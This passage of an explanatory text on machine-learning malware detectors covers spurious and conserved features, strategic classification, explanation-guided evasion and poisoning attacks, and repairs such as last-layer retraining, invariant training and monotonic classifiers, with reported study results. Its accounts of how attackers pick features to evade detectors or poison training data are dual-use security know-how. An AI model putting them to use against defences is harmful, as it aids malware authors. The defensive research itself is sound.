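It is tempting to assume that spurious features are easy to change and task-related ones are hard. PDF files, which can contain scripts that attack the program used to open them, provide examples of all four combinations:

| | Easy to change | Hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the task | The word "JavaScript", if the detector only counts one spelling and the format allows others | The script that carries out the attack when someone opens the file |
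| Unrelated to the task | Whether the file names an author | The entry that lists the document's pages, which malicious and harmless files both need |

The author field is a typical spurious correlation. Tong and colleagues observe that features strongly associated with malware often reflect attackers' "laziness". Malware authors leave such fields empty because they have had no reason to fill them in, but they could start at any time.

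The page entry is the opposite case. A malware author has to keep it because removing it can break the script, but ordinary documents need it too. A defender who chose features only for their resistance to change might select it and learn almost nothing from it.

A relevant feature that is easy to disguise can still be worth using, because not every malware author will disguise it. But the defender should expect it to become less useful once malware authors learn that detectors rely on it. Sometimes the defender can change how the detector measures the feature. For example, if the detector converts every spelling of "JavaScript" to a standard one before counting, respelling the word no longer changes the count.

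### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop the malware from doing its harm. They looked for such features in three PDF detectors that use yes-or-no features. Two, SL2013 and Hidost, record how the objects in a file are connected. The third, a version of PDFRate, records keywords and other content.

To find the conserved features, the researchers removed one object at a time from malicious files and ran each result in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records a program's behaviour. If the malicious behaviour continued, the corresponding feature was not conserved. They then replaced the remaining candidates with objects from harmless files and ran the sandbox again. A feature could be essential in one malicious file and optional in another, so they dropped it if it was optional in at least three times as many files as it was essential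 in.

Only 8 of 6,087 features were left for SL2013, 7 of 961 for Hidost and 4 of 135 for PDFRate. Most concerned scripts or actions that start when someone opens the file.

Ordinary feature selection did not find the eight conserved features. When Tong and colleagues trained a version of SL2013 limited to eight features, only three of the conserved ones were selected. All eight were included only when the limit was raised to 510. Feature selection picks the best predictors in existing data, without any information about which of them an adversary could remove.

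Accounting for the conserved features during retraining made the detectors more robust. Tong and colleagues retrained SL2013 and Hidost on simulated attacks that changed only the feature vectors, first without restrictions and then with the conserved features held fixed. They tested the retrained detectors with EvadeML, an automated system that alters real PDFs and checks in a sandbox that they remain malicious. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

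| Detector | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on altered feature vectors | 62% | 70% |
| The same, with conserved features held fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Retrained on files altered by EvadeML | 96% | 98% |

The last row has the best result for SL2013, but those detectors had trained on the attack that Tong and colleagues used to test them. Against a different attack, which only adds features, most of the detectors retrained this way caught none of the altered files, while the versions that held conserved features fixed caught all of them.

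Restricting a detector to conserved features can make it less accurate and still leave it open to attack. A version of SL2013 with only its eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely, but when it raised false alarms on 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware, far too much for practical use. Other attacks defeated detectors of this kind. One exploited a flaw in how the PDFRate implementation read files, and the version with only conserved features then caught nothing.

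As that failure shows, a detector receives only a record of the script, and the record can be incomplete even though the malware cannot work without the script. The process-writing import in the earlier three-feature detector has the same weakness, because packed malware can use the function while hiding it from the list of imports. A defender therefore has to check both whether the malware needs the behaviour and whether the behaviour always leaves the trace that the detector measures.

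Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for yes-or-no values and tested the idea only on PDFs. It is less clear what conserving a measurement such as entropy would mean, because a small change may leave the malware working while a large one may be impossible.

### Gaming and improvement

Economists and computer scientists study a more general version of this problem under the name strategic classification, where people change their features because they know that a classifier will judge them. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), Miller, Milli and Hardt assume that each person picks the action *a* with the greatest benefit after costs:

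a* = argmax [f(x + a) − c(a; x)]

Here x is the person's current features, f is the reward that the classifier gives, and c is the cost of the change. As an invented example, suppose getting past a detector is worth 10 to a malware author, adding some strings costs 1, and stealing a signing key costs 50. The author will add the strings if either change would work, but will leave the program as it is if only the key would work.

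Miller and colleagues distinguish two results of such changes. In gaming, the classifier's verdict changes but the truth doesn't. In improvement, the truth changes as well. They measure the average improvement that a classifier f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the quality that the classifier is supposed to judge. If I(f) is above zero, the classifier encourages improvement.

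One example is a company that prefers software engineers who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to meet this preference will improve. If skilled engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' chances of being hired but not their skill. Both explanations predict the same correlation in the company's existing data, so the company may not be able to tell from that data alone which one is right.

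A program is malware if it does harm. An attacker who disguises the code that encrypts a victim's files is gaming the detector, but if the attacker removes that code, the program is no longer ransomware. When a feature is conserved and the detector measures it reliably, the attacker can change it only by removing the harmful code.

Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing classifiers that encourage improvement requires solving a causal problem. Suppose we know which variables are directly linked but not which is the cause in each pair, and we have a procedure that always finds a classifier that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. To learn the direction of a link between A and B, we treat B as the quality to be improved and assume that changing A takes no effort and changing anything else takes too much.

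The procedure looks for a classifier that rewards a change in A that raises B. If A causes B, such a classifier exists, so the procedure must find one. If B causes A, changing A does not affect B, so the procedure must report failure. The result therefore shows the direction of the link, and repeating the procedure for every link gives all the directions. The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that raises its effect on average.

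The theorem means that a defender needs causal knowledge from somewhere, such as an experiment or an expert who understands the malware. Tong and colleagues' sandbox tests are one way to get it, because they involve changing the program and observing whether it still does harm.

A classifier can also encourage improvement when it uses effects rather than causes. An exam score is an effect of what a student knows, but if studying is easier than cheating, a rule that rewards high scores can make students learn more. Miller and colleagues work out a mathematical case of this kind, in which the result depends on how difficult each possible change is relative to the others. This is less reassuring for malware, because malware writers want the harm and will usually accept some extra effort to keep it.

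Gaming isn't always bad. A legitimate developer who stops packing a program to avoid a false alarm is gaming the detector by this definition, because the verdict changes without the program becoming any less harmful, but the new verdict is correct. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) extends the framework to cases where changing a feature may change the true outcome, and distinguishes causal, non-causal and unobserved variables. Unobserved variables are important for static malware detectors, whose inputs contain little information about what a program does when it runs.

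### Using explanations to test robustness

A defender with thousands of features needs some way to decide which ones to check for manipulability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, a paper also known as *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2023), proposed a score based on SHAP. They call it accrued malicious magnitude, or AMM:

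AMM = (highest SHAP value − lowest SHAP value) × number of files above the feature's mean SHAP value

The first part measures how far the feature can move the detector's output. The second counts the files in which the feature's contribution leans more towards malware than average, because changing the feature might matter in those files. A feature with a range of 0.5 and 100 such files scores 50, while one with a range of 0.2 and 400 such files scores higher, at 80.

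Sun and colleagues trained four detectors on features from Drebin, using 5,560 malicious and 5,560 benign Android apps, and tested them on malware in which they had changed up to 75 features with high AMM scores. The detection rate of LightGBM, a tree-based model, fell from 96.87% to 14.36%. When they instead chose 75 features by how often each occurred in malicious and benign apps, the rate fell only to 76.88%. The other three detectors missed nearly all of the malware altered using AMM.

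The effect on commercial products was smaller. Of 60 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, an average of 33.69 flagged the original malware and 23.31 flagged the altered versions, so the changes reduced detections by about 10 per file. Sun and colleagues write that their approach bypasses 36.69 engines on average, but that figure includes about 26 that had already missed the original files.

A high AMM score did not guarantee that anyone could change the feature. In one detector, a random forest, 26 of the 75 features with the highest scores were impossible to manipulate, which Sun and colleagues believe made some attacks less effective. After AMM identifies features that could matter to an adversary, the defender still has to check whether a real program could change in that way.

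The features that contributed most to a detector's accuracy were not always those most useful to an adversary. Sun and colleagues compared AMM with SAGE, which scores each feature's contribution to accuracy, and found only 26 features in the top 75 of both lists. They then trained one detector without the top 220 AMM features and another without the top 220 SAGE features. The first caught 87.78% of ordinary malware, and the second caught 80.56%.

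The figures on altered malware were about 78% and 67%, but they are not directly comparable because each detector was tested on files altered according to the other list. The experiment also did not let the adversary study the new detector and choose again, as a real one would.

Sun and colleagues argue that their altered apps still work because the added code never runs. That assumption is worth testing, since Scano and colleagues later found that additions that should have been harmless often broke the apps. Sun and colleagues also suggest dynamic analysis as a defence, because code that never runs does not change a program's behaviour. That holds for their attack, but *Tarallo* (2025) shows that real programs can evade behavioural detectors too, although the need to keep the program working makes evasion somewhat less effective.

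### Why checking only the top-ranked features is not enough

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, asked whether explanations of a fooled classifier point to the features that the researchers had changed. They altered the feature vectors of inputs to eight classifiers until the verdicts changed, then explained the verdicts using LIME for malware and SHAP for images.

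For a malware detector, Amich and Eshete's main measure is the share of changed features that, according to the explanation, pushed the verdict towards "benign". If they changed ten features and four of them pushed it that way according to the explanation, the share is 0.4. They consider the link between changes and explanation weak if the share is below 0.5.

On average, the link was weak for 45% of altered inputs per classifier. The explanations also indicated that 36% of the changes had pushed in the wrong direction, towards the original verdict. But the averages conceal large differences:

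| Classifiers | Altered inputs with a weak link |
|---|---:|
| Two static malware detectors, trained on EMBER | 3% and 5% |
| Five behavioural malware detectors | 33% to 67% |
| One image classifier | 56% |

The 45% is high mainly because five of the eight classifiers used behavioural features. For static detectors like most of those discussed here, the explanations nearly always agreed with the changes. But there were only two static detectors, so it is unclear how general this is.

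A weak link also doesn't mean that the changed features had no effect. They were the only differences in the input, so together they must have caused the new verdict. Some may have counteracted others, and the measure counts decisive and trivial changes equally. The explanations may also have been wrong. Amich and Eshete acknowledge that LIME may be inaccurate for complex models such as random forests, and that both methods can give slightly different results from run to run.

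The study used only feature vectors, so some of the changes may be impossible in a real program. Even so, it matters to defenders who investigate a missed file by reading its explanation, because the top features may not be the ones the adversary changed. Defenders can better find those by comparing the file with an earlier version, if one exists, and testing the differences directly.

Ranking features by importance can mislead a defender even if every explanation is correct. Suppose a detector flags files that score 4 or more, and a malicious file scores 6. The most important feature contributes 2 points, and the file's author cannot change it. The detector also uses 25 minor features that each lower the score by 0.1 when present, and the author can easily add all of them. Adding them lowers the score to 3.5, so the detector misses the file. A defender who checked only the ten most important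 features would have missed this weakness.

The defender can avoid this problem by first listing the features that an adversary could easily change, however low they rank, and then testing how far changing them together can move the score. Attribution scores can still help the defender decide what to test first. When Amich and Eshete used explanations to choose which features to change, the classifiers' average accuracy on the altered inputs fell by a further 13.4 percentage points.

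### Influence over the training data

So far, the adversary has only changed programs that an existing detector will classify. An adversary may also influence what the next detector learns. Security companies need millions of labelled files, and Severi and colleagues point out that these companies often get them from services where anyone, including a malware author, can submit programs.

The adversary does not choose the labels, which usually come from antivirus products, but can still create a spurious correlation with correctly labelled files. If enough harmless programs with an unusual property enter the training data, the detector may learn to treat that property as a sign of safety. Severi and colleagues found that the explanation methods defenders use to find influential features can also help an attacker choose which features to exploit in this kind of attack, known as poisoning.

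Judging whether an adversary could manipulate a feature therefore includes examining the feature's history in the data. A defender can check whether its association with benign software also holds in files from sources that outsiders cannot add to, such as programs obtained directly from publishers. If the association appears only in public submissions, the defender has reason to distrust it, but not proof of an attack, since the two collections may differ for innocent reasons. The check is most important for features that are easy to add to a working program, because an adversary could put them in harmless files before the detector is trained and in malware afterwards.

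## Repairing the detector and testing it again

A team that has found a spurious or easily manipulated feature can change the detector's inputs, training data, or training method. The main repairs differ in how much they reduce accuracy and in what they leave unprotected.

### Deleting or merging features

The simplest repair is to delete the feature and retrain the model. To measure how much this worsens detection, Gimenez and colleagues compared detectors trained on all the EMBER features with detectors trained on their own 40 features. They also tried an automatic method that used 1,033 altered programs to identify the EMBER features that known attacks had lowered, then deleted those features.

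They then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. In the table, AUC measures accuracy, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. "Resisted" is the share of programs that the detector still caught after every attack.

| Features | Random forest: AUC | Resisted | Boosted trees: AUC | Resisted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All EMBER features | 0.962 | 81.0% | 0.975 | 75.0% |
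| EMBER without the features that attacks had lowered | 0.952 | 100% | 0.938 | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked features | 0.946 | 98.5% | 0.923 | 99.0% |

The loss of accuracy was modest. But Gimenez and colleagues appear to have used the same package of attacks to choose the features and to test the detectors, so a new kind of attack might do better against them.

Deletion fails when other features carry the same information, as they did in the nPrintML intrusion detector.

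An alternative is to merge features. Bostani and colleagues grouped correlated Android features and replaced each group with a single yes-or-no feature, which is "yes" only when an app has enough of the group's features. Adding one string to an app then rarely changes the detector's input. They report up to 55% better robustness against realistic attacks than Sec-SVM, an earlier hardened version of Drebin. However, the method groups features only by correlation, so all the features in a group may result from the same spurious cause.

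### Rebalancing the data

Rebalancing changes how often a feature accompanies each label. If packed programs are as common among the benign files as among the malware, packing alone no longer predicts the label. A team can collect more examples of the rare combinations of feature and label, give those examples more weight in training, or discard examples of the common combinations until every combination has the same number.

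*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports results for the last option. In the Waterbirds dataset, birds are pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and 95% of the birds in the training set have the background that matches their type. Discarding training images until the four combinations of bird and background were equally common raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 89.1%. But the smallest combination had 56 images, so the balanced set used only 224 of the 4,795 training images. On the sentence pairs in MNLI, the same method raised the worst group's accuracy only from 65.9% to 68.9%.

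Rebalancing requires someone to know the shortcut and label the examples that contain it. It is also impossible if there are almost no examples of one combination of feature and class, such as unpacked malware.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues propose a method that needs much less balanced data, called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The last layer of a neural network typically computes a weighted sum of the internal features z that the earlier layers have extracted:

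score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

DFR replaces only these weights:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small dataset with equal groups, using a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the third step on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

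| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group: before | After | Overall: before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Mentions of social groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The overall figures weight each group by its frequency in the training data, where the shortcut usually works, so some loss is expected when a model stops using the shortcut.

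DFR works because ordinary training often teaches a network to extract the relevant features as well as the spurious ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, a network trained normally on Waterbirds scored 93.7% on its worst group, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. DFR fails if the earlier layers have not learned to extract the relevant feature. This happened with images of a handwritten digit above a car or truck, when the digit predicted the label perfectly in training and was much easier to learn than the vehicle.

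It can also fail if one internal feature responds to both the shortcut and the real evidence. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. On images without patches, DFR raised accuracy for malignant lesions from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it for benign ones from 94.3% to 77.7%. Heat maps suggested that some of the remaining internal features responded to the lesion when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one.

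Heat maps are weak evidence on their own, but the accuracy figures also suggest that patches still mattered. The retrained classifier scored 98.6% on malignant images with patches and 95.8% on benign images with patches, much better than on images without patches. The balanced data may also have introduced a new shortcut, because Le and colleagues had to paste patches onto the malignant images, whereas the patches on the benign images were real. The new last layer could have learned to detect pasting, but they did not test this.

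For malware, DFR works only on neural networks, because tree-based detectors have no final layer to refit. SHIFT, described earlier, also requires a neural network, but it relies on a person to reject internal features rather than on balanced data.

### Training for features that stay predictive

Invariant training needs data from several environments, such as places or periods, between which the shortcut's usefulness varies, but it does not require anyone to name the shortcut. *TIF* (temporal invariant training framework; Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Android malware.

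Ordinary training pools all the apps and minimises the average error, so a string that predicts malware well in spring but badly in autumn can still receive a large weight. TIF instead assigns an app observed at time *t* to a window

e = ⌊(t − t_min) / Δ⌋

where t_min is the earliest date and Δ is usually a month. Training then has two stages. The first minimises the average over all months of

classification loss + α × contrastive loss

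The contrastive loss gives each class several learned reference points, because malware families differ too much for one point to represent them all. It pulls apps towards the most similar points in their own class, spreads those points out, and keeps the two classes apart. This stage is meant to extract a wide range of useful features.

The second stage continues from the same network and minimises

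classification loss + α × contrastive loss + β × invariance penalty

For the penalty, each month has a number sₑ, set to 1, that multiplies the model's output. The penalty is the average over months of

(∂ loss in month e / ∂sₑ)², at sₑ = 1

It is zero when making the outputs slightly more or less confident would not reduce the error in any month.

A model with one feature shows why this favours stable features. Suppose the model outputs +a if the feature points to malware and −a if it points to a benign app, and the feature is right for a proportion pₑ of the apps in month e. The derivative is then

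a × (σ(a) − pₑ), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

and σ(a) is the model's confidence. If the feature is right 90% of the time in one month and 60% in another, no single confidence matches both. The penalty disappears only when a = 0, which means ignoring the feature. If it is right 80% of the time in both months, the model can use it with 80% confidence and pay no penalty. In practice the penalty is only one part of the objective, so it discourages unstable features without ruling them out.

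#### TIF's data and results

Zheng and colleagues collected 308,637 benign and 48,707 malicious apps from 2014 to June 2025. An app counted as malware if more than four antivirus products flagged it. They trained only on apps from 2014, holding back a fifth of them for validation, and tested on later apps.

They applied TIF to three detectors: DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's strings; Malscan, which measures the centrality of sensitive API calls in an app's code; and BERTroid, which uses a language model to process an app's permissions. The table shows F1 scores averaged over time.

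| Test year | DeepDrebin | With TIF | Malscan | With TIF | BERTroid | With TIF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.928 | 0.842 | 0.902 | 0.771 | 0.833 |
| 2018 | 0.726 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.755 | 0.686 | 0.726 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.717 | 0.676 | 0.713 | 0.609 | 0.653 |
| 2025 | 0.616 | 0.654 | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.547 | 0.588 |

TIF improved every detector in every year, but it only delayed their decline. DeepDrebin with TIF scored 0.815 in 2017, about the same as ordinary DeepDrebin in 2016. The average gain was larger for malware families in the training data (5.78%) than for new ones (3.17%).

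Much of the early gain came from the first-stage contrastive loss, which alone raised DeepDrebin's 2015 score from 0.859 to 0.902. Adding the invariance penalty barely changed that score, to 0.900. The penalty helped more later, raising the 2023 score from 0.637 to 0.662. The best window length also depended on the horizon, with monthly windows doing better until 2018 and quarterly ones from 2019 to 2023.

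A simpler method called T-stability, which restricts unstable features in the original linear Drebin, scored only 0.824 in 2015. By 2021 it nearly matched TIF, scoring 0.716 to TIF's 0.717.

TIF did not reduce accuracy in these tests. It made each pass through the training data take about three times as long for DeepDrebin, but the finished detector is no slower. When Zheng and colleagues added TIF to a system that updates its detector with newly labelled apps, the system needed 38 updates instead of 65. They updated the detector whenever its true F1 score fell below 0.90, but a company could not know that score without labelling the new apps.

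Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) did so in *More Is Never Less*, using 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them monthly. Without an attack, TIF's F1 score was 39.6%, compared with 37.5% for DeepDrebin. An attacker who knew the model and could add code from benign apps got 100% of the previously detected malware past both detectors.

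### Does stability show that a feature is task-related?

Zheng and colleagues call a feature temporally invariant if it stays about as common as it was in the training data and continues to separate malware from benign apps. A persistent quirk of data collection can meet both conditions, because neither depends on what the feature means. For example, if the malware and the benign apps come mostly from different stores every month, an app's origin will predict its label equally well throughout, and the invariance penalty won't discourage the model from using it.

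TIF's most important features include likely examples. For Airpush, a family of apps that push unwanted advertisements, the top two in the training data were a standard identifier from Android layout files and a link to the Play Store. They were also the top two for ordinary DeepDrebin. The identifier is little evidence of what an app does. The link could be relevant, since adware may advertise other apps, but it could also be a trace of the app's origin, as in the earlier AndroZoo experiment. Zheng and colleagues emphasise other highly ranked features, such as a signal that the user has become active, which adware can use to time its advertisements. These features are more plausibly related to the task, but not because they are stable.

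A task-related feature can also be unstable. An early version of Airpush used a timer to show notifications every 24 hours. Android 8.0 restricted background activity, so a later version used a different mechanism for the same purpose, which changed the code that revealed that purpose.

Stability is therefore evidence that a feature will remain useful on similar data, but not evidence that the feature belongs to the task. Splitting the training data by store or label source, as well as by date, would expose more quirks of how the data was collected, though not those that all the sources share.

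### Monotonic classifiers

A monotonic classifier prevents attackers from hiding malware by adding harmless-looking content. If every feature of x′ is at least as high as the same feature of x, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′)

In a weighted sum like Drebin's, forbidding negative weights is enough to ensure that adding a feature, such as a link to the Play Store, never lowers an app's score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) explain in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that features typical of benign files still help set the threshold during training but can no longer lower a file's score.

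Gimenez and colleagues prove that this works no matter how much an attacker adds, as long as the attacker's changes can only raise features. Such changes can't lower the score, so a detector that flagged the original program still flags the altered one. They also prove the converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier applied to suitably transformed features.

The drawback is that the detector can no longer use any evidence that an app is safe. Herzog and colleagues compared ordinary and monotonic versions of several detectors under the attack they had used on TIF, with up to 100 pieces of benign code added to each app. "Evaded" is the share of initially detected malware that escaped detection after the attack.

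| Model | Ordinary: F1 | Evaded | Monotonic: F1 | Evaded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5% | 100% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 100% | 13.1% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 96.5% | 38.4% | 0% |

MalSets is Herzog and colleagues' own design. A text model converts each string in an app into numbers, and a small network turns these into a list of evidence values. For each position in the list, MalSets keeps the highest value that any string produces. If S is the original set of strings, A the added ones and r the resulting list, then

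r(S ∪ A) = max(r(S), r(A)) ≥ r(S)

A sum with no negative weights turns the list into a score, so adding strings cannot lower the score. MalSets can also use strings that first appear after training, which made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period. MalSets still lost about a fifth of its F1 score when made monotonic, but it did slightly better than ordinary DeepDrebin. The size of the loss depends on the data. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small set of PDFs.

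The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or hide features, for instance by packing. It also fails if adding content can lower a feature's value, as it can when the feature is a proportion. On the full EMBER features, Gimenez and colleagues' monotonic network resisted attacks on 71.5% of programs, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites studies in which MalConv remained vulnerable to appended content even without negative weights.

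Gimenez and colleagues' solution, ERDALT, puts a layer in front of the monotonic network. This layer learns combinations of features that known attacks cannot lower. For example, an attacker may replace the Windows function CreateFile with an equivalent one, which lowers one count and raises another but leaves their sum unchanged. ERDALT resisted attacks on 96.0% of programs, with an AUC of 0.930 compared with 0.916 for the ordinary network. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of change in its training examples.

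Monotonicity also removes only spurious signs of safety. A detector can still treat packing as strong evidence of malware, and the developer of a harmless packed program can no longer offset that evidence with a valid signature.

### Running the program

None of these repairs can recover information that packing hides from a static detector, but running the program can. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing to dynamic analysis for this reason. They also suggest using non-negative weights with features from dynamic analysis, and *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) explores a similar combination.

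The main drawback of running files in a virtual machine is the time and equipment it takes, rather than lower accuracy, though malware that recognises the virtual machine can still evade detection. A company could run only the files with uncertain static scores, but it would then miss malware that the static detector scored as clearly benign.

Behavioural data can contain spurious correlations too. For example, if a team runs old malware after its control servers have shut down, a model may learn to treat failed connections as a sign of malware. In *Pick Two*, a talk on the trade-offs in malware detection, Demetrio says the search for such correlations has mainly covered static analysis and is only beginning for dynamic analysis.

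### Why one shortcut can replace another

Training favours whatever reduces error on the available data, so a detector that loses one shortcut may switch to another instead of to task-related features. Suppose a detector can use shortcut A, which is right for 95% of the files, shortcut B, which is right for 92%, or a task-related feature, which is right for 85%. If a team deletes A, the retrained detector will use B, and its accuracy will fall by only three points, whereas switching to the task-related feature would have lowered it by ten. The team might mistake the small drop for a sign that the detector had learned the task all along.

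The packing study described earlier seems to show such a switch, from traces of a compiler to certificate bytes. The authorship classifiers that recovered most of their accuracy without unused code may have learned the programmers' real style or some other quirk of the competition. A small loss of accuracy after a repair therefore does not show that the repair worked. The replacement feature may also be easier for an attacker to change than the original.

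### How to retest the repaired model

The repaired detector needs the same investigation as the original, on data that played no part in training it or choosing the repair:

1. Collect files from a different source, such as another app store or security company. Have analysts check at least a sample of the labels, since antivirus products may make the same mistakes on both sources.
2. Compare the old and new detectors at the same rate of false alarms. Measure important groups separately, such as packed benign programs and unpacked malware.
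3. Repeat the search for influential features from the beginning. Checking only the old feature would miss its replacement.
4. Edit working programs to change the old feature and the new candidates, separately and in related groups. Run both detectors on the edited files to find out whether reliance on the old feature has fallen and reliance on another has risen.
5. Judge whether each feature that affects the output belongs to the task, using the objective written before the repair.
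6. Judge whether an adversary could change each feature. Then attack the new detector with methods chosen for it, because altered files that fooled the old one may no longer be the most effective.

If accuracy falls on the new source, the detector may have another shortcut, or the new files may be harder to classify. Training a second detector on part of the new source helps distinguish these explanations. If the second detector does well on the rest of that source, the files are not inherently hard, although it may have learned a shortcut of its own.

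If the retest leads to another repair, the team needs fresh data for the next round. Otherwise it may choose repairs that happen to suit one test set, and the new source will gradually become as misleading as the old one.
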